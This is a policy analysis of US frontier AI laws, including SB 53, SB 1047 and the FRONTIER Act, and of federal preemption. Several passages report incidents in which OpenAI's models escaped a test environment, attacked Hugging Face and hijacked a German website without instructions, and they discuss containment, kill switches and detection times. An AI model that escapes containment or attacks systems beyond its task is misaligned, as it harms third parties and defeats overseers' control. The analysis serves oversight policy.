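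Outsiders have also read the frameworks closely. The Midas Project used OpenAI's framework to challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and Zhu coded 710 commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Outsiders find it much harder to check whether developers keep these commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist.

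The evidence that the laws put effective pressure on developers is weaker. No state appears to have announced a penalty under a frontier AI law, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older statutes. In February, OpenAI promised to clarify the wording at issue in the Codex dispute. But the latest Preparedness Framework in Zhu's September study was still the April 2025 version, although OpenAI had published a separate framework for regulators in May.

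Most of the evidence about whether developers changed their practices concerns changes in what they promised to do. Zhu found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share was 78 percent in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent afterwards, a difference too small to credit to the law.

Nobody can yet measure the last step, a reduction in harm. The incidents of 2026 don't show that the law that took effect that January failed, because models were also becoming more capable and there might have been more incidents without it.

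### Scores for transparency and safety

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024.

These averages aren't directly comparable. Much of the 2024 rise came from a new method that let companies submit information they had never published. The 2025 edition then changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. That edition came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it can be at most a baseline for measuring the law's effects, provided later editions keep its indicators.

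The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven experts grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to June 3, about five months after SB 53 took effect. The table compares the five developers that SB 53 most likely covers.

| Developer | Transparency score, change from 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 |
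|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Down 5 points | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Down 14 points | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | Down 6 points | C | C |
| Meta | Down 29 points | D | D+ |
| xAI | Not scored in 2024 | D | F |

OpenAI's lower grade may mean little, because the index's text still gives the company a C+. The safety grades don't suggest that SB 53 raised standards. Of the five developers, one improved, two stayed level and two fell. SB 53 probably doesn't reach Chinese companies in practice, and of the three graded in both editions, one stayed level and two fell. However, the Chinese companies differ from the American ones in too many ways to be a proper control group, and five months is a short time to see an effect.

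For this edition, the institute gave the graders a summary of the relevant California, New York and Illinois provisions as background, so the laws may have influenced the graders' standards as well as the companies' behavior. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven graders founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

A higher score in either index does not necessarily mean a safer system. In the transparency index, a company can earn points by disclosing its energy use, which has no bearing on whether its model could help someone build a weapon. AI21 Labs ranked in the top three, but the training computation it disclosed in 2024 was 0.6 percent of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model.

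The safety index relies mainly on what companies publish or tell the institute, which can't verify their claims. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI's tests covered so many dangers. OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, and in July models undergoing one of its cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face. The graders judged how much OpenAI tested and had little information about whether it could run the tests safely. The ranking may still have been fair, since broad testing can reveal dangers.

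No published study appears to score developers' frameworks against SB 53's ten topics. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria in December 2025. Repeating that assessment on the 2026 frameworks would at least show whether the documents had improved.

### Other reasons developers may have changed

European law is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. According to Zhu, companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. When OpenAI published its framework for regulators in May 2026, it could have been responding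 to European law, California law or both.

The wording of a framework sometimes suggests which rules it was written to meet. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises to justify any material update within 30 days, in language that Zhu found almost identical to SB 53's. It also promises a changelog, which the European code requires but SB 53 doesn't. Anthropic therefore seems to have written one document for both sets of rules.

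Meta offers a rough check on the code's influence because it publicly refused to sign in July 2025. Its 2026 framework still added more commitments than any other revision Zhu studied, so signing the code can't be the only reason companies added commitments. However, Meta must comply with the AI Act itself.

Voluntary commitments explain the existence of safety frameworks better than SB 53 does. Anthropic's policy dates from 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 other companies promised to publish theirs. SB 53 added legal enforceability, so its effect should appear in whether developers keep their commitments, which outsiders can rarely check.

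Customers' demands may explain some of the differences in general transparency. The top three companies in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know where a model's training data came from before building a product on it. But Amazon also focuses on business customers and scored in the middle. Customers have less reason to ask for a study of whether a model could escape human control, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

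The incidents of summer 2026 are the most likely cause of the changes that followed them. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, neither of which SB 53 required. The first half of 2026, before the July attack, is the best period to look for SB 53's own effects. But even that period includes the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April, after which the White House became much more concerned about frontier AI safety, according to CSIS.

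### What only SB 53 can explain

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the clearest candidate for a practice that California's law alone caused, because the matching duties in New York and Illinois haven't begun and no European rule requires companies to report to California.

Outsiders also know very little about internal use. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. That testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

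The summaries are confidential, and the office doesn't appear to have published how many it has received. A developer might also have done the same assessment without the law, in which case only the filing is new. To show a safety benefit, the state would need a case where preparing a summary led a company to add a safeguard, or where an official read one and asked for a change.

### Whether SB 1047 would have required a report

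*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". The Hugging Face attack gave supporters of stricter rules a concrete example. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Wiener has since won election to Congress (Pho, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, 2026).

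His claim could mean either that OpenAI would have had to report the attack or that the bill would have prevented it. He is probably right about the report. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a reportable incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways. Two of these were a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both seem to fit, because OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them and attacked a real company without instructions to do so.

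OpenAI could still have argued that an attack with limited damage didn't increase the risk of a critical harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But it couldn't have relied on the lack of proven deception or the fact that the models were being tested, because SB 1047's reporting duty made no exception for either.

A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. A report made by that deadline would have come too late to help Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the attack lasted two and a half days, and that OpenAI took a week or more after the models first misbehaved to recognize them as its own. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

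Reports of earlier incidents could have been much more useful. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI knew about that incident at the time and had to report it within 72 hours, California would have had a warning roughly two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general could then have asked a court to order safer testing, if he could show that OpenAI was violating the bill. The benefit depends on what OpenAI knew in May, which is also a central question in California's lawsuit.

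### Whether it would have prevented the attack

This is much less certain, because some of SB 1047's strongest rules had an exception for testing. A developer had to assess a model's dangers before using it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation", and couldn't go ahead with that use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. The state could have argued that the test wasn't reasonable because the models had a way to reach the internet, but the bill didn't define "reasonable evaluation".

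The bill's shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch, did apply during training and testing. But it would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't realize its models were attacking anyone until the attack was over.

California is now reconsidering a shutoff. Governor Newsom's September order asked experts to consider one but didn't require it, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that he included a kill switch in his policy recommendations in November. A power to halt releases wouldn't by itself stop an unreleased model from escaping a test.

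A more promising part of SB 1047 was its duty of reasonable care, which had no exception for evaluations. The maximum penalty for a first violation that harmed property or involved theft would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, or at least $10 million for a new model that the bill covered. That is ten times SB 53's maximum. The threat of such a penalty might have persuaded OpenAI to isolate its test environment properly, though nobody can prove that it would have.

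Audits might have helped too. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let work on mandatory audits begin and required companies to do more to prevent loss of control. But developers would not have had to start hiring auditors until 2026, and the state's binding audit rules would not have been due until January 2027, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environment before July.

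All of this assumes that SB 1047 would have been in force by then. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that, by their estimate, the bill would have moved state AI policy forward by about two years. But Colorado signed its AI law in 2024 and then postponed and replaced it, so SB 1047 might not have been in force by then even if it had been signed.

### The argument that stricter rules would only add paperwork

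Some critics argue that stricter duties would have produced more documents without making models safer. SB 1047 would have required many documents from developers, including a safety protocol, test records, an audit report, a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and a similar statement within 30 days of a model's release.

The attack gives this argument some support. OpenAI already had a safety framework and a supposedly closed test environment, but its models still escaped. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company could complete all the required paperwork and still lose control of a model.

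But the argument doesn't apply to the whole bill. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care and to be able to shut down a model, and a court could have ordered them to comply. Even the safety protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule, and OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" measures would probably not have met the earlier bill's standard.

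Opponents also said the danger was remote, and in 2024 eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical." The events of 2026 have badly weakened that objection, at least for loss of control. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks federal regulation would be better, but that is a separate question from whether the bill would have worked.

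### Measurements a state could start now

A state could begin by saving copies of what developers publish before a new law takes effect. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), a study of California's privacy rules, used a similar method. Its researchers checked the websites of all 522 registered data brokers and saved their privacy policies in June 2025, just before a reporting deadline, and again 45 days after the deadline. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 less than four weeks remained to make a similar record.

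California could also publish how many companies have sent it internal-use summaries and how many summaries each was due to send. These counts would show whether developers are complying with the duty without revealing anything about their models.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs they cover and how well each developer detects incidents. Suppose one developer reports 12 escapes in 3 million agent runs and another reports three in 100,000. The first reports four times as many escapes, but its rate is four per million runs, compared with 30 per million for the second. If the first developer is also better at noticing escapes, the real difference is larger.

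States should therefore record time to detection as well. For each incident, a developer would report the dates when the model first broke its restrictions, when staff noticed, when they understood what had happened, and when they warned any victim. If reports rise while detection times fall, better monitoring may explain part of the increase. New York's DIGIT office could probably require these dates by regulation, whereas SB 53 requires only the date of the incident. Developers could also run drills in which a harmless agent leaves a test environment and staff have to find it.

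From 2028, Illinois could track what happens after each audit. For every deviation an auditor finds, the state should record whether the developer corrected its practice, how long that took, and whether the same problem appeared the next year. It should also record when the developer resolved a deviation by loosening its framework, since the next auditor would otherwise count that as an improvement.

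## Deciding what a federal law should override

Illinois's audits of frontier developers start in 2028, and it will take several more years to learn whether they work. Congress could end the audits, and most other state experiments, before they produce any results. The main federal proposals since 2025 would all override at least some state AI laws, but they differ in how many they would override and what they would replace them with.

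### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress overrides state laws that conflict with it. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it overrides. In implied preemption, Congress doesn't mention state law, but a court finds that the federal law overrides it because a company can't obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because federal regulation of the subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

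Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York kept its 72-hour deadline. A developer could obey both by reporting within 72 hours, but it could still argue that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate, and that New York's deadline defeats that purpose. The outcome of such arguments is hard to predict, which is a good reason for Congress to write an express clause.

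An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. Under a ceiling, states may not demand more than federal law does. A moratorium blocks state rules without creating federal ones to replace them.

An executive order can't override state AI laws by itself. It is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, whereas the Constitution makes only itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An agency's regulations can override state law, but only if a statute authorizes the agency to issue them. The president can have government lawyers challenge a state AI law in court, but a judge has to agree that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress also controls federal spending, so an agency that withholds a grant because of a state's AI law must show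 that Congress allowed that condition.

### From a moratorium to a federal replacement

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Negotiators tried a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. California hadn't yet passed SB 53, the country's first frontier law, which the moratorium would have made unenforceable from the start.

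The White House then tried to put a moratorium into the annual defense bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Lori Trahan is a Democratic representative from Massachusetts and a sponsor of the two main House proposals. Members of Congress objected in a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), and the plan failed.

In December 2025 the president's executive order created the task force to challenge state AI laws and, as CSIS notes, outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, but the case led to an agreed pause in enforcement, not a ruling against the state. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

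The politics changed in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would have set federal rules on frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers.

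Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not spare existing laws. The summary mentions no expiry date.

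Stan, citing Reuters, reported that a Senate draft from September would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and they hadn't published text showing which state laws they meant to override.

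In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it would override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Where the proposals stand after the midterms

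None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

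Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). That leaves the Senate draft in doubt, because two of its three negotiators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair.

Trahan is updating FRONTIER for the new Congress. Her version would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest laboratories and require developers to report near misses. It would also let the government order corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

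Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than FRONTIER, with narrower preemption, to pass early in 2027. He estimated that Democrats could have 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute thinks the veto creates an opening for lighter regulation (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Both forecasters have clear views on what Congress should do.

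### How far a few words can reach

Small differences in the wording of an express preemption clause can determine whether many state laws survive. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) examines the June draft's phrase "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so judges would have no direct precedent for interpreting it.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, places the phrase "specifically regulating" between two more familiar ones. A clause that displaces state laws "relating to" a subject covers almost any law connected with it. The federal law on junk email displaces only a state law that "expressly regulates" the subject, so a judge mainly has to read the state law's text. Bullock thinks judges would read "specifically regulating" functionally, asking whether a state law in effect controls how companies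 develop models.

His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate. If the ban had stood, a state could have imposed any slaughterhouse rule by writing it as a ban on sales.

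The same reasoning could threaten a chatbot law. A state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm would probably survive as a rule about deployment if a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, but it might be overridden if the company could comply only by retraining the model. SB 1119, California's law on children's chatbots, faces a further risk of being overridden because it requires companies to assess dangers before release, and the June draft's definition of development includes safety evaluation before deployment.

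Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly displace California's training-data law and its rules on automated decisions, Colorado's SB 26-189, and parts of a Texas AI law. Supporters who wanted to replace only the three frontier laws would therefore have displaced several others too. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office had acknowledged that the draft would displace the training-data law and part of a California watermarking law.

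FRONTIER mostly fixes the problem by overriding state law in three named areas instead of all AI development. According to the sponsors' summary, it preserves generally applicable laws, rules about how people deploy and use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, though he still saw flaws.

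### What federal drafters took from the states

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from the three state laws it would displace. It takes from California the threshold of 10^26 operations, most of the definition of catastrophic risk, the duty to "write, implement, comply with" a framework, and the 30-day deadline for justifying a material change. The ownership filings come from New York, with the same percentage thresholds. The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including the test of whether a developer has "substantially complied".

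The drafters also repaired several weaknesses in the state laws:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing vague ones.
- Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.
- The 72-hour deadline would start when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.
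- Commerce would receive unredacted copies of the documents that developers publish with redactions.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a framework published 30 days late could cost a company $30 million.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable under this text, because OpenAI lost control of its models. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a brief escape that did no damage doesn't count.

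FRONTIER also changes which developers have the heavier duties. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would be exempt from the framework and audit duties. It could still be fined for failing to publish a transparency report or report an incident, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers.

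Some of FRONTIER's provisions are weaker than the state provisions they are based on. Its list of topics for a framework leaves out two of SB 53's ten: applying safeguards based on test results, and managing the risks of a company's own use of its models. Commerce could restore both by regulation. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, but FRONTIER bans only knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports. Commerce could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so it couldn't extend the law to smaller models if they became dangerous.

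### What would happen to each state provision

The table compares the three federal texts detailed enough to judge. The moratorium predates several of these state laws, so its column shows how it would have affected them. The entries are probable results, since no court has interpreted any of the texts.

| State provision | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
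|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Lost | Replaced by something stronger | Replaced by something mostly stronger |
| Incident reports | Lost | Mixed: no injury needed, but no duty to report deception | Replaced by something stronger |
| Illinois's audits | Lost | Replaced by something stronger | Replaced by something stronger for the largest developers, similar for others |
| Ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Lost | Lost | Replaced by something stronger |
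| Whistleblower protection in the frontier laws | Lost | Replaced by something weaker for reports of danger | Probably kept |
| California's training-data summaries | Lost | Lost | Probably kept |
| Chatbot rules | Mostly lost | Mostly kept, but rules on training or testing at risk | Kept |
| Deepfake rules | Lost if specific to AI | Bans on sharing kept, bans on building certain tools at risk | Kept |
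| Suits under general state law | Kept | Kept | Kept |

An Illinois auditor compares a developer's conduct with its promises. Under FRONTIER, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

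In return, a licensed assessor would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Injured people or their families could sue only by proving willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so negligence would not be enough. Commerce could still revoke a careless assessor's license. The immunity would override state law, although it is in a different section from the bill's main preemption clause.

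The House's June draft would protect employees who report violations of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Bullock considers this a serious defect because legal AI development could still endanger the public. The other House text, FRONTIER, has no whistleblower section. State protections should survive it because they fall outside its three areas, but employees in most states would gain nothing.

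All three texts would leave general state laws in force, so California could continue a case like its lawsuit against OpenAI. It might lose one argument, because prosecutors could no longer cite a breach of SB 53 to show that a business practice was unlawful. They could perhaps cite a breach of the federal law instead, but a company would probably argue that the state can't enforce federal duties this way.

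### The case for a single national law

National security is the most persuasive reason for federal control. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign governments and weapons, and they already test models from the leading developers. A state emergency office can receive a report about a stolen model but can do little to find out who stole it.

Bullock adds that a federal agency takes years to build and should exist before a crisis. He points to June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Whatever the merits of that decision, officials made it with powers Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company had no established way to contest it. FRONTIER would provide for written findings, time limits and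 court review for such orders.

The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for the federal testing center, about 50 times what California's Department of Justice had expected to spend on an earlier version of SB 53. But Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and the sponsors' summary of FRONTIER mentions no such funding.

This is a strong argument for passing a federal law but a much weaker one for overriding state laws. Congress could fund the testing center, license assessors and create emergency powers while letting California keep SB 53.

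The argument for a single set of duties directly supports preemption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The current state rules are fairly easy for frontier developers to follow, because one framework can satisfy all three states. A patchwork would become a more serious concern if states adopted different safety tests or began licensing different auditors.

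Another argument for preemption is democratic. California has about an eighth of the country's population, but its rules shape products that people use everywhere, and a voter in Ohio can't vote out a California legislator. At a September 2025 hearing whose title raised the possibility of "Californication", Thierer, of the R Street Institute, urged a House subcommittee to act promptly on a national framework.

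The argument that one state shouldn't make decisions for people who can't vote there is weak against SB 53, because making a company publish a safety framework takes nothing away from people in Ohio. It would be much stronger against a state licensing system. If California could stop a company from releasing a model, people in Ohio might lose a useful product because of a decision they had no vote in. Congress could wait until a state adopts such a system before overriding it.

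### What preemption could cost

A federal law's strength depends on the people who enforce it. The Justice Department, which would bring federal cases under FRONTIER, also has orders to challenge state AI laws. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought the legal powers were worth creating, because officials might use them later if the evidence of danger grew.

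FRONTIER softens the loss of state enforcement by letting state attorneys general opt in, receive reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and it could resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a stronger state case. Congress could reduce that risk by letting states object in court to a settlement.

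Preemption would also leave officials less variation to learn from. Although the state laws were never a controlled experiment, officials could still compare them to learn whether Illinois's audits and New York's oversight office revealed more than California's reports. Federal drafters have already learned from the states, taking FRONTIER's audit duty from an Illinois law signed the same month.

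The greatest loss from federal preemption may be the ability to correct mistakes. Utah narrowed its disclosure law after a year, and Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect. Congress moves more slowly, and Bullock worries that it could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely while models become more dangerous. Preemption would also block state laws that nobody has written yet, including laws that might seem necessary in 2028. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brad Carson of ARI said the June draft would turn the floor set by current state laws into "a federal ceiling".

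States don't always act quickly, though. California knew by August that its reporting rule probably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, but hadn't fixed the rule by early December. A federal agency with the power to write regulations could sometimes respond faster than a state legislature. FRONTIER lets Commerce write regulations on frameworks and on what incident reports must include, but not on the definition of an incident.

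The change from state to federal rules could also leave a gap. The summary doesn't mention a delayed start for preemption, so suppose Congress passed FRONTIER on March 1, 2027, and its ban on state rules began immediately. Developers' duty to maintain a framework under SB 53 would end that day, but the federal duty wouldn't begin until March 2028. Commerce would have until late August 2027 to set up a system for incident reports. A short amendment could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

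Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces a state rule only where it creates a robust federal rule on the same subject. That seems reasonable for incident reports, where FRONTIER's rule is clearly better than the states' rules. A permanent ban on stricter state audit or disclosure rules is harder to defend, because nobody yet knows how strict those rules should be. If the ban expired after three years, as in the June draft, a bad guess would do less damage, but the ban would still block state laws during years when AI may change a great deal.

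### State laws that accept federal rules

Each of the state frontier laws already lets a developer meet some of its state duties by following suitable federal rules, so developers can avoid duplicate work without Congress overriding the state.

California's clause covers incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. Once a developer tells the office that it intends to use the federal rule, following that rule counts as following California's, even if the developer reports only to the federal government. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general can still seek a penalty.

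If FRONTIER became law without its preemption clause, its 72-hour reporting rule would probably qualify as a substitute for California's. A developer could then send one report to the Commerce Department instead of separate reports to the federal and California governments. California could still act if a later administration stopped enforcing the rule, and could withdraw its approval if Congress weakened the rule.

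Illinois accepts federal rules only if they require outside audits that also cover incident reporting, and it isn't clear that FRONTIER would qualify. Under FRONTIER, an auditor would check each year whether a developer had followed its own framework, which must describe how the company responds to incidents. The auditor wouldn't necessarily check whether the company had reported every incident the law required it to report.

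These clauses save companies less trouble than preemption would. Three states could reach three different conclusions about the same federal rule, and any of them could add new duties the following year. The clauses also don't resolve the complaint that one state's voters are making rules for the whole country, because the state still decides whether the federal rule is good enough.

Congress could write a similar arrangement into federal law. An equivalent federal rule would override a state rule only while the responsible agency was enforcing it. If enforcement stopped, the state rule would apply again. Developers would normally have a single set of duties, and states would still have a reason to maintain their own expertise. Deciding when enforcement had stopped would be difficult, since a lack of cases wouldn't prove it.
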